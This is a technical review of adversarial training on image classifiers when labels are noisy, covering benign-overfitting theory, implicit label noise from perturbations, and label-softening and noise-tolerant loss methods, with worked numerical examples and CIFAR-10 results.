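TRADES can fit random labels even under attack, so smoothing alone does not rule out memorisation. This raises the questions of whether any method can reliably find a robust classifier when some labels are wrong, and whether a classifier that fits wrong labels robustly must become easier to attack elsewhere. Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers and small networks.

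### Two clusters in 100,000 dimensions

One example can illustrate all of these results. Each input has d = 100,000 coordinates and belongs to one of two classes, cats and dogs, whose centres are at μ and −μ, each at a distance of 30 from the origin. An input is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The training set has n = 100 examples, 10 of which have the wrong label. The attacker can move an input a straight-line distance of up to ε in any direction.

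The best classifier has a flat boundary halfway between the centres. New inputs lie about 30 from it, give or take 1, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in any single direction. An attacker with a budget of 10 almost never succeeds against this classifier, but no classifier can do better than guessing once the budget reaches 30.

Over all 100,000 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 316, so any two training examples are about 450 apart, even within the same class. Their balls of allowed perturbations are far from overlapping at any useful budget, so by the 2ε rule some classifier fits all 100 labels robustly. The lower bounds for all interpolating classifiers don't show that harm must occur here, because they rely on mislabelled examples within ε of other inputs.

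### Learning without fitting the wrong labels

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm for training robust linear classifiers. They assume that every label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half, and that all inputs lie more than ε from the boundary of some linear classifier. The inputs can otherwise have any distribution.

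They first remove the attack from the problem. A linear classifier predicts the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩, the dot product of its weight vector w and the input x. If we scale w so that an attack can change this score by at most ε, an example with label y (+1 or −1) is robustly correct exactly when its margin s = y⟨w, x⟩ is greater than ε. The algorithm therefore only has to find a w for which few examples have a margin of ε or less.

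The usual way to do this is to minimise the hinge loss, which is 1 − s/ε for margins below ε and zero above. Label noise distorts it. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and an input lies 2ε from the boundary on the correct side. Its loss is 0 with the correct label and 3 with the wrong one, so the average is 0.3. At a distance of 3ε the average is 0.4, so the loss discourages the classifier from keeping inputs far from the boundary. Montasser and colleagues use different slopes:

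loss(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/ε) if s ≤ ε, and λ(1 − s/ε) if s > ε

The loss on a correctly labelled input now falls slightly as its margin grows. With λ = 0.1, the average loss at 2ε is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.18, and at 3ε it is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.18. The decrease from correct labels cancels the increase from wrong ones, while inputs on the wrong side of the boundary still raise the average loss. The algorithm sets λ slightly above η, so the average loss falls as correct margins grow. The loss is convex, so a standard gradient method can minimise it.

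With high probability, the resulting classifier has a robust error of at most η + τ on noisy labels, for any τ > 0. The bound includes η because even a perfect classifier disagrees with that share of the labels. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/τ, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η), so it grows as the noise rate η approaches one half. The guarantee holds at a budget of ε/2, which Montasser and colleagues can raise to cε for any fixed c < 1.

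The proof depends on the noise being random. The two slopes cancel only if every input has the same chance of a wrong label, but human annotators mislabel some inputs more often than others. Setting λ also requires knowing the noise rate. If the errors can be arbitrary, it is computationally intractable to learn even an ordinary linear classifier that is slightly better than guessing.

### When fitting wrong labels does little harm

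Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied linear classifiers that do fit the wrong labels. Their data consist of two clusters, as in the example, with noise that has no heavier tails than a Gaussian. Label errors may depend on the input, provided that the noise rate is small. The number of dimensions must satisfy

d ≥ C · max( n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ) )

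where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is a large constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The budget has to be below the margin of the training data and a small fraction of ‖μ‖. If ‖μ‖ also grows faster than the fourth root of d, the adversarial risk, measured on noisy labels, approaches the noise rate, so the classifier is almost always right about the true class. In the example, the right-hand side is 90,000 for C = 1 and δ = 0.05, and the fourth root of d is about 18. The example therefore has the right proportions, though the true constant may be larger.

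Fitting a wrong label does little damage here because the noise in different examples is almost perpendicular. If training starts from zero weights, the first gradient step adds up all the examples, each multiplied by its label. The 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones leave 80μ, which has length 2,400, and the noise adds a vector of length about 3,200 in a random direction. New inputs lie at a distance of about 18 from the resulting boundary. After this step, the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, because a mislabelled example adds its own squared length, about 101,000, to the score for its given label, while the other examples subtract only about 73,000.

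With further training, the classifier's boundary approaches the one with the largest margin. Every training example, mislabelled or not, is then at a distance of about 38 from the boundary, while new inputs are at a distance of about 14. At a budget of 10, the classifier errs on fewer than one new input in 100,000.

Chen, Cao and Gu found the predicted pattern in simulations with 50 training examples, 10% label noise and up to 2,500 dimensions (d). When ‖μ‖ grew like d^0.3 or d^0.4, adversarial risk fell steadily towards 10%. When it grew like d^0.2, the risk fell at first and then rose. The classifiers fitted all the training labels in every setting.

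Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with two layers, of which only the first is trained. Their conditions on the dimension are similar. The robust training error reaches zero, and the robust test error stays near the noise rate for budgets up to

ε ≤ (‖μ‖² / C) · √(n/d)

which is about 28/C in the example. The network starts with very small weights, and its training is almost linear. It fits every training example after one step, just as the linear classifier does in the example.

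Wang and colleagues question whether Chen, Cao and Gu demonstrated benign overfitting, since they did not show that their classifier has a small robust training error. This objection matters little in the limit of long training. If the budget is strictly below the margin of the data, Chen, Cao and Gu's classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which fits every training label robustly. Convergence may be slow, however. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

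### More data can make the same fit harmful

Fitting wrong labels does more damage if the training set grows but the dimension stays the same. The table shows how far a typical new input lies from the boundary in the two-cluster example. The best possible distance is 30.

| Training | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, full training | 20.6 | 28.3 |
| 10% wrong labels, one step | 18.1 | 27.7 |
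| 10% wrong labels, full training | 14.3 | 11.0 |

More data moves the boundary closer to the ideal one when the labels are correct, but makes the classifier less robust when it is fully trained on data with wrong labels. At a perturbation budget of 10, adversarial error then rises from almost zero to about 16%. Natural error stays near zero because new inputs are still 11 standard deviations from the boundary.

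The 900 correctly labelled examples now pull each mislabelled example strongly towards its true class, so the classifier needs a larger correction to fit each wrong label, and it needs 100 corrections instead of 10. As in the earlier regression example, these corrections add up, and they account for about four fifths of the useless part of the weight vector. After only one step, the classifier has not fitted the wrong labels and is almost as robust as one trained on correct labels.

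This does not contradict the theorems of Chen, Cao and Gu or Wang and colleagues. With 1,000 examples, n‖μ‖² is 900,000, nine times the number of dimensions, so their condition fails. The training examples are still about 450 apart, so a robust fit can be harmful even when the examples are far enough apart to make it possible.

The damage also depends on the budget. With 100 examples, a budget of 10 does almost no damage to the fully trained classifier, but a budget of 15 raises its error to about 74%. The classifier trained for one step has an error of only 0.1% at a budget of 15.

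### Why regression looks worse

Hao and Zhang found that adversarial error goes to infinity when the linear model with the shortest weight vector fits noisy labels. In the two-cluster example, all training examples are the same distance from the boundary after full training, so the trained classifier is also the shortest model that predicts exactly +1 or −1 for each of them. The same weight vector is therefore harmless according to one line of research, while its adversarial error goes to infinity according to the other.

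The noise level accounts for much of the difference. Hao and Zhang's theorem requires the variance of the label errors to be much larger than T/n, where T is the total variance of the many weak features. In the case with 100 training examples, T/n is about 1,000, while flipping 10% of labels between +1 and −1 gives a variance of only 0.36. In the earlier regression example with a million weak features, T was 1, n was 10,000 and the label errors had a variance of 0.01, which is 100 times T/n. Hao and Zhang describe Chen, Cao and Gu's result as consistent with theirs because it assumes low noise.

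Some errors that matter in regression also don't affect classification. If dogs have the label +1, the model with 100 examples predicts about 0.38 for a typical new dog. An attacker with a budget of 10 can lower this to about 0.12. This is a substantial error in regression, but the prediction is still positive, so the model still classifies the dog correctly.

Adversarial training does not change the final linear classifier in this example. The attack reduces every training example's distance from the boundary by exactly ε, so the boundary with the largest margin stays the same. But in regression, adversarial training prevents an exact fit, because an attacker can always move a nonconstant linear prediction away from its target. It then acts much like a penalty on long weight vectors. Hao and Zhang's divergence result is for a model trained in the standard way, so it does not show that adversarial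 training would fit the noise in the same way.

### Harm from fitting correct labels

Interpolation can reduce robustness even without label noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied data in which the number of dimensions is a fixed multiple of the number of examples. In their classification setting, the inputs form one cluster around the origin rather than two, and the sign of the first coordinate decides the class, so many inputs lie close to the true boundary.

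In one experiment, linear classifiers were trained adversarially on 1,000 examples with 8,000 dimensions, and the attacker could change each coordinate by 0.1. Some of the classifiers had a ridge penalty, which discourages long weight vectors. Once the penalty was weak enough for the classifier to fit every training example robustly, weakening it much further substantially increased both natural and robust error. Stopping training early avoided much of this increase.

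The reason may be how the classifier spreads its weight across coordinates. This attacker can shift a linear score by up to 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1, the shift is at most 0.1 if all the weight is on the first coordinate, but about 8.9 if the weight is spread evenly over all 8,000. The score itself is typically about 1 in size. To keep even the examples near the true boundary at a distance from its own boundary, the classifier has to use the noise in their other coordinates, which spreads the weight. A penalty lets it accept small margins on a few examples instead. Donhauser and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture supported by simulations.

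The perturbations could have introduced errors, since an attack can push about 8% of these inputs across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that could not push inputs across it, and the overfitting remained. They also derived exact formulas for the risks in the limit of many examples and dimensions, and evaluating these numerically showed the same benefit from the penalty.

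In the two-cluster example with correct labels, one training step and full training give nearly the same boundary. No data point lies close to the ideal boundary, so the classifier can fit them all without distorting its weights.

Donhauser and colleagues' regression result is also compatible with Hao and Zhang's finding that the shortest exact fit stays robust without noise, because Hao and Zhang study whether the error stays bounded, not whether another model would do better. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and there are eight times as many dimensions as examples. The fitted vector then has a length of only about 0.35, so the error under attack stays bounded. But at an attack budget of 0.4, the formula gives a robust squared error of 1.09, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

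Donhauser and colleagues found that flipping some training labels reduced the robust error of their unpenalised classifier. With enough wrong labels, the classifier could no longer fit every example robustly, so training no longer produced the largest-margin boundary, which harms robustness. A well-chosen penalty still worked better at every noise level they tested, and they do not recommend adding wrong labels.

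### How far the assumptions are from images

With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, Chen, Cao and Gu's condition would require about 35 billion colour values per image for a training set as large as CIFAR-10's. The 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would satisfy it for only about 22 training images. Wang and colleagues suggest that medical data, with few patients and many measurements per patient, come closer to this setting. Photographs also do not form two clusters with independent noise in every pixel.

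Chen, Cao and Gu tested the effect of the data distribution in the published version of their paper (2023). They kept only the CIFAR-10 images to which a Gaussian mixture model assigned a high likelihood, then trained a ResNet-18 adversarially. Robust overfitting almost disappeared for airplanes and automobiles, and became much milder for all ten classes. This suggests that the distribution matters, but the filter probably also removed unusual images, and such images can themselves reduce robustness. The experiment used the original labels, so it did not test whether fitting wrong labels would be harmless on the filtered images.

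*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. The paper models each input as one patch that identifies the class and several patches of random noise. At small attack budgets, the attention learns normally. At moderate budgets, the attack cancels what the attention would learn, and the network behaves like a linear model, which can still be robust. At large budgets, the test error becomes large. All the labels in this model are correct, so the network overfits the noise in the patches, and the theorem does not cover wrong labels.

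No theorem appears to cover a deep network that fits wrong labels on a dataset with more examples than dimensions. Wang and colleagues suggest studying datasets with similar numbers of examples and dimensions as a next step. The example with 1,000 training points suggests that fitting wrong labels without harm would be harder there.

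## How perturbation makes correct labels unreliable, and how softer labels help

Robust overfitting occurs even when nearly all the original labels are correct. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) attribute this to label noise that adversarial training itself creates. A perturbed image keeps the original image's label even though the attack has moved it towards another class. This mismatch is implicit label noise, as opposed to inherent label noise, which is the wrong labels already in the dataset.

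For example, suppose each input is a single number and comes from one of two equally common classes, cats and dogs. Cats follow a Gaussian distribution centred at +1 and dogs one centred at −1, both with variance 1. The probability that an input at x is a cat is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1. If an attack moves that input by 0.5 towards the dogs, the probability falls to 0.73, so the chance that the label "cat" is wrong rises from 0.12 to 0.27. Adversarial training still uses "cat" as a one-hot label, which gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0.

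The table shows the probability that "cat" is wrong after attacks of different sizes.

| Original input | No shift | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 12% | 18% | 27% | 50% |
| x = 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The best classifier for these data predicts "cat" above zero and "dog" below. Its predictions differ from 16% of the labels on clean inputs, and from 31% after every input has moved by 0.5 towards the other class. The best boundary is still at zero, but a network that fits every label now has to predict differently from the best classifier on about twice as many inputs.

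### How the noise depends on the budget and the data

Dong, Liu and Shang treat the true label of an input as a random draw from the class probabilities at that input. Label noise is then the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. They assume that the original labels contain no errors, so 88% of inputs at x = 1 are labelled "cat", which is the correct share. After the shift, 88% of them still have that label, although the correct share is now 73%.

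The total variation distance measures this mismatch. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is 0.15 here. Averaged over all inputs, it gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, apart from sampling error. The main theorem turns this into a bound on the noise p in the perturbed training set:

p ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m/L) − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N)

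The data quality q is the average true probability of the given label on the clean inputs. L limits how fast the true probability changes as an input moves, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability near the input. N is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The last term is the sampling error, about 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The rest of the bound grows in proportion to ε while ε is small, and it grows faster when q is lower.

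If every clean label is certain, q is 1 and the first term disappears, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that there will be any noise. This is a serious gap, because most photographs in CIFAR-10 are fairly unambiguous. The proof also relies on a point where the label is completely certain. The two Gaussian classes have no such point, although their labels clearly become less reliable under attack.

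In a separate example, Dong, Liu and Shang consider many identical images that are certainly cats. By their definition, if an attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 90% for each image, at least about 10% of the labels become wrong. Because the attack changes every training image, a slight effect on each can produce a high noise rate.

### The link to robust overfitting

To separate the effect of the labels from that of min-max training, Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a network they had already trained adversarially. They then ran standard training on this fixed set with the original labels. At a large budget, such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the unperturbed images or on images with Gaussian noise, even when the noise had a radius of 80/255. Perturbation alone is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, which can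 occur even when the attack does not change during training.

The amount of overfitting also varied as the theory predicts. Under adversarial training, it disappeared at small perturbation budgets, and at the usual budget of 8/255 when the training set contained only the images whose labels an ensemble of networks predicted with the highest probability. But this selection probably also removes mislabelled and unusual images, which can reduce robustness for other reasons, so the result does not show that implicit noise caused the overfitting.

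*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* independently attributes robust overfitting to one-hot labels. It argues that some images lie close to the decision boundary, and that a network should not be certain about their perturbed versions. If so, the same images should be hard for every network. Rankings of all training images by adversarial loss agreed closely between two networks with different random seeds, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). Difficulty is thus mostly a property of the images, although it could come from inherent label noise as well as from perturbation.

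The size of the gradient during training is another sign of unreliable labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Soften to Defend* that under PGD-AT, the gradient's size stayed nearly constant until the first cut in the learning rate, then rose unevenly until the end of training. In standard training the gradient normally shrinks towards zero, but it can grow in this way when many labels are wrong.

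Dong, Liu and Shang also looked for double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. In standard training, researchers had usually seen this pattern over epochs only when the data contained many wrong labels. Researchers studying robust overfitting had previously found only the rise, so they treated it as separate from double descent. Dong, Liu and Shang trained for around 1,000 epochs, several times longer than usual, mostly at a constant learning rate and without weight decay. Robust test error fell, rose and fell again in a large network, fell and then rose in a medium-sized one, and fell throughout in a small one.

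Robust overfitting may therefore be the early part of a double-descent curve. Typical runs stop at 200 epochs. They also cut the learning rate sharply, which delayed the second fall in test error in these experiments. The resemblance to training on noisy labels supports the theory, but it cannot show that the labels of perturbed images are wrong.

### A threshold for CIFAR-10

Kienitz and colleagues also used the blurred averages from their test for bends in the boundary to estimate when labels become unreliable. If an average shows no recognisable object, or shows one from the other class, a perturbation that turns the image into that average makes the original label wrong. They therefore set the upper limit on the budget for adversarial training at R*, the smallest distance from any image to its average. For CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578 in straight-line distance, less than half the 1.375 that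 the 2ε rule would allow.

To compare this with the usual budget, Kienitz and colleagues calculated how many values an attacker has to change by 8/255 to move an image by 0.578:

(0.578 / (8/255))² ≈ 340

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing about 11% of them is enough to pass the threshold. At 4/255, it takes about 1,360 values. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that a 4/255 budget is safe because an image has only 1,024 pixels, but their distances cover all three colour values of each pixel. Changing every value by 4/255 moves the image by 0.87, well past the threshold, so by their measure only budgets below about 2.7/255 are safe.

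However, a perturbation of that size reaches a blurred average only if it points in the right direction. R* is also a minimum over the whole dataset, so it marks the distance at which at least one label becomes doubtful. Test accuracy did not change measurably when the 132 averages closest to their images were added to the training set.

A larger experiment used 26,608 averages. The distance from each average to its original image was less than half the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour in the other class. Adding these averages to the training data lowered test accuracy when they kept the original image's label and raised it when they took the neighbours' label, which supports the idea that inherited labels are unreliable for such averages. On SVHN, though, both versions reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, inherited labels also improved accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise,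 from 52.1% to 60.0%.

### If people cannot see the change

One objection is that an adversarial perturbation leaves the true class unchanged by definition. If anyone looking at a photograph would still see a cat after a change of 8/255, the label "cat" is still correct. Likewise, in the Gaussian example, a cat that an attacker moves from 1 to 0.5 is still a cat, and the 27% figure applies only to inputs that occur naturally at 0.5.

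Implicit noise and ordinary label noise have different effects, partly because implicit noise concerns probabilities. Suppose 100 perturbed photographs look so ambiguous that 90 should be labelled "cat" and 10 "dog", but all 100 are labelled "cat". With ordinary label noise, all 100 should be labelled "cat", but 10 are labelled "dog". The total variation distance between the correct and assigned label distributions is 0.1 in both cases. A network that fits the ordinary noise predicts the wrong class for ten photographs, while one that fits the implicit noise predicts the most likely class every time, but with too much confidence.

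Too much confidence can still harm robustness. To predict "cat" with near certainty under the worst perturbation of an ambiguous photograph, a network may have to move its decision boundary into a region of dog images. It would then misclassify some dogs, much as training on the correctly labelled plate makes a network misclassify apples.

It is harder to establish whether the true probabilities change at 8/255. A direct test would be to have several people label each image before and after the attack. Dong, Liu and Shang instead argue that an adversarially trained network approximates the true probabilities, and they prove a bound on its error, measured as a total variation distance. The proof divides the training images into small balls and needs many images in each. At the usual budget, hardly any two CIFAR-10 images fit into the same ball. The first term of the bound is then above 4 for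 δ = 0.05, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Larger balls reduce this term but increase another.

Human annotators sometimes disagree with the official CIFAR-10 labels, which suggests that some labels are uncertain even before the attack, though carelessness probably explains some of the disagreements.

Li, Yu and colleagues report results for adversarial weight perturbation that weaken the case for implicit noise as the main cause of robust overfitting. This method trains a network to tolerate small changes in its own weights, and it keeps one-hot labels. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack falls only from 50.6% at the best epoch to 49.9% at the last, while PGD-AT's falls from 47.7% to 40.2%. One-hot labels on perturbed images therefore do not necessarily cause robust overfitting.

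The other result comes from *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They selected training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. The labels of these images should be the least reliable after a full-strength attack. When they reduced the perturbation of these images to that tenth, natural accuracy improved but robust accuracy hardly changed. If unreliable labels on these images were a major cause of poor robustness, robust accuracy should have risen.

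The case for implicit label noise is therefore strongest for ambiguous images and large perturbation budgets. For typical photographs at 8/255, the experiments show that one-hot labels encourage overfitting, which is a good reason to soften them even if every label is correct.

### Correcting labels with a first network

The simplest soft label comes from label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over all classes. This treats "ship" and "dog" as equally plausible for a perturbed cat. Dong, Liu and Shang use a network's own predictions instead, in four steps:

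1. Train a first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. For each adversarial example x′, divide the network's class scores z by a temperature T before applying the softmax: f(x′; T)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T). A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.
3. Mix the result with the one-hot label: new label = λ · f(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · one-hot label.
4. Train a second network adversarially on the new labels.

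On CIFAR-10 they use T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. Suppose the first network gives a perturbed cat probabilities of 70% for "cat", 20% for "dog" and 1.25% for each of the other eight classes. The temperature changes these to about 51%, 22% and 3.3%. After mixing, the new label is 61% "cat", 18% "dog" and 2.7% for each other class.

Earlier work used this kind of self-distillation with fixed values of T and λ. Dong, Liu and Shang choose them automatically, by minimising the average negative log-probability of the correct class on held-out adversarial examples. In expectation, this quantity is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the mixture included the held-out image's own one-hot label, λ = 0 would always give a perfect score, so Dong, Liu and Shang use the predictions of an overfitted network instead.

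The method's two theorems guarantee little as stated. Each guarantees only that some T or some λ brings the label no further from the true probabilities than before, which is already true of T = 1 and λ = 1. More usefully, the proof of the first theorem shows that if the first network classifies an adversarial example correctly and the clean label was certain, then some temperature makes the network's probabilities at least as close to the true ones as the one-hot label is.

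The practical results are better. Under AutoAttack, PGD-AT's accuracy fell from 47.4% at its best epoch to 41.4% at its last. The method's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 46.3% with fixed values of T = 2 and λ = 0.5, and only from 49.1% to 48.8% with automatic values. On CIFAR-100, the automatic version raised accuracy at the last epoch from 19.8% to 26.2%. The method requires a second full round of adversarial training. It also uses one temperature for the whole dataset, so it can correct the average level of confidence but not the errors on individual images.

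### Averaging a network's earlier predictions

Temporal ensembling needs no second network. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* combines this older technique with PGD-AT by keeping a running average pᵢ of the network's predictions for each clean training image xᵢ. After every epoch the average changes to

pᵢ ← 0.9 · pᵢ + 0.1 · f(xᵢ)

The training loss for the image is then

CE(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) + w · ‖f(xᵢ′) − p̂ᵢ‖²

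where p̂ᵢ is the average, rescaled to add up to one. The weight w rises gradually to 30, so the network first learns the easy images from their one-hot labels. Later, the penalty discourages sudden changes of prediction.

A two-class example shows how strong this penalty is. Suppose the average prediction for a cat mislabelled "dog" is 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". At full weight, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of about 15%. The average then moves slightly towards this new prediction, so the next prediction can move a little further towards "dog". If the network minimised the loss exactly in every epoch, "dog" would take roughly 150 epochs to reach 50%. The penalty only delays memorisation, but training would normally end first.

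With the original CIFAR-10 labels, temporal ensembling raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 50.6% at the best epoch and from 41.8% to 49.6% at the last epoch. Natural accuracy at the best epoch fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. The gain at the last epoch was larger on SVHN, where robust accuracy rose from 38.2% to 50.6%.

Self-guided label refinement, the method of Li, Yu and colleagues, also averages earlier predictions, but it builds them into the label. At each step t it computes

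p̃ₜ = α · p̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · [λ · f(x) + (1 − λ) · f(x′)]

label = r · p̃ₜ + (1 − r) · one-hot label

The bracket mixes the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image, which is meant to balance natural accuracy against robustness. The averaging includes predictions from the middle of training, when the network is less confident in its mistakes than at the end.

The weight r sets how far the label moves from the recorded class. In one set of experiments, robust accuracy was 43.7% with r = 0, 54.9% with r = 0.2 and 48.3% with r = 0.8, while natural accuracy dropped to 69.1% at r = 0.8. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the method reached 51.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 50.2% at its last. It also raised the last-epoch accuracy of TRADES from 46.8% to 50.1%.

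### Adding wrong labels on purpose

*NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reduces robust overfitting by making some labels wrong. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm picks a new random subset of the training set, initially 5%, and replaces its labels with random wrong ones. It then runs one epoch of PGD-AT or TRADES on the altered labels. If robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, averaged over a ten-epoch window, has started to fall, the algorithm multiplies the percentage of wrong labels by 1.1 for PGD-AT, up to a maximum of 60%, which takes 27 increases to reach.

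Adding label noise during training can help because the noise changes in every epoch. If the dataset mislabels a cat as "dog", that label stays the same in all 120 epochs, so the network can lower its training loss by memorising it. If the algorithm flips a new 10% of the labels in each epoch, a correctly labelled cat has the label "cat" in about 108 epochs and each of the nine wrong labels about once. Memorising any of those wrong labels would raise the loss in later epochs.

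The flips also make the network less confident. At a steady flipping rate of 40%, the average loss on an image is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 60% to the recorded class and about 4.4% to each of the other classes. Label smoothing would set the same targets, so training with flips no longer pushes the network towards certainty about any training image.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the effects of flipped labels on the perturbation and on the weight update separately. When they used wrong labels only to build the perturbation, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, because the network learns little about robustness from the images a misdirected attack produces. When they used wrong labels only for the weight update, robust overfitting became milder, and robust accuracy at the last epoch rose as the flipping rate increased to 30%. Higher rates, especially early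 on, could make training collapse, so the algorithm starts with a low rate. Using the same wrong labels in both steps worked slightly better still.

Random flips work better than the equivalent label smoothing, but it is unclear why. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 48.7% to 47.9% with *NoiLIn*, but from 48.7% to 45.2% with label smoothing on the same schedule. For a given perturbed image, both methods produce the same average weight update, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The difference must therefore come from the random variation between epochs or from the effect of the flips on the attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that the loss and gradient of individual images varied more with flips, but acknowledge that they can't fully explain the benefit.

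### A newer alternative to one-hot labels

Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that one-hot labels can confuse a network because every perturbed version of an image gets the same target, however close it lies to the decision boundary. Their method makes two augmented copies of each image, such as different crops, and attacks both. It then blends the two adversarial images and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same mixture of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. The method adds this term to the usual loss and uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary.

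On CIFAR-10, Wang, Ye and colleagues report 82.8% natural accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for a version of their method built on an existing method with weight averaging. They list 82.0% and 50.1% for temporal ensembling, and 82.3% and 50.8% for RPAT, a 2025 method. On CIFAR-100, their basic version had higher natural accuracy than temporal ensembling (58.5% against 56.5%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (25.7% against 26.3%). Many of the competing figures come from other papers with different training recipes, so differences of a point or less mean little. Progress on this measure has been modest since 2021.

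### Results on data that are already mislabelled

The table compares the four earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the original labels. It shows robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, at the best and last epochs, for PGD-AT with a ResNet-18 or a close variant. The last column lists the tests in which the training data already contained wrong labels.

| Method | PGD-AT alone | With the method | Tests on mislabelled data |
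|---|---|---|---|
| Label rectification | 47.4 → 41.4 | 49.1 → 48.8 | None in the main experiments |
| Temporal ensembling | 47.7 → 41.8 | 50.6 → 49.6 | None in the main experiments |
| Self-guided refinement | 47.7 → 40.2 | 51.2 → 50.2 | 40% symmetric noise, no robust accuracy given |
| *NoiLIn* | 48.1 → 43.3 | 48.7 → 47.9 | 5–50% symmetric noise, better than PGD-AT throughout |

All four methods improve results at the last epoch much more than at the best epoch. With correct labels, early stopping would achieve most of the same gain. The methods could be more valuable with noisy labels, where PGD-AT loses far more accuracy late in training, but there is little evidence for this.

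*NoiLIn* reports the most relevant test, in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues added symmetric noise to CIFAR-10's labels at five rates between 5% and 50%, then compared PGD-AT with and without further random flips. PGD-AT did better with the flips at every noise rate. The flips mainly reduce the benefit of memorising wrong labels rather than correcting them, because a cat permanently labelled "dog" still has that label in most epochs as long as the flipping rate is below 50%. The algorithm uses a clean held-out set to decide when to add more noise, and people with mislabelled data may not have one.

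Li, Yu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels drawn at random. With one-hot labels, training accuracy approached 100%, so the network had memorised the wrong labels. With refined labels, training accuracy stayed below the share of labels left untouched, and accuracy on clean test labels rose steadily instead of falling. Li, Yu and colleagues do not specify whether this experiment used adversarial training, so it is weak evidence about robustness. They also derive a guarantee that their method tolerates symmetric noise at rates below 90% for ten classes, but it holds only approximately.

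How far a soft label can correct a wrong one depends on the weight it gives to the network's predictions. Call this weight s, and suppose again that a cat has the label "dog". The soft label favours "cat" only if

p(cat) − p(dog) > (1 − s)/s

where p is the network's prediction. For rectification with s = 0.8, the difference has to be more than 0.25. If the first network gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 22% after temperature scaling, the new label is 41% "cat" and 38% "dog", and the error is corrected, just. For self-guided refinement with r = 0.2, the difference would have to be more than 4, which is impossible. At that setting, refinement can make a wrong label less extreme but can never overrule it.

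Rectification also works only if the first network has not memorised the wrong label. With 40% symmetric noise, PGD-AT memorises many wrong labels by the last epoch, so a network from an earlier epoch would probably be a better source of labels. Human errors are harder to correct this way, because the first network can learn the annotators' regular mistakes as rules. Its probabilities would then support the wrong label at every epoch.

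## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

Another approach keeps the recorded labels instead of softening them, and replaces cross-entropy with a loss for which random labelling errors do not change which classifier is best. The theory comes from standard training, and Chen and colleagues used it to build an adversarial training method called NRAT (noisy-robust adversarial training).

### Why a constant sum is enough

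Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss L symmetric if the losses for all K possible labels of an input add up to the same constant C, whatever the classifier f predicts:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C

Let R(f) be the average loss with correct labels and R_η(f) the average loss with symmetric noise at rate η. A label stays correct with probability 1 − η and becomes each wrong class with probability η/(K − 1). The losses for the wrong classes add up to C minus the loss for the correct one, so

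R_η(f) = (1 − η) · R(f) + (η/(K − 1)) · (C − R(f))
= ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · R(f)

The term ηC/(K − 1) is the same for every classifier. The factor in front of R(f) is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Noise therefore does not change the ranking of classifiers, so the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on correct labels.

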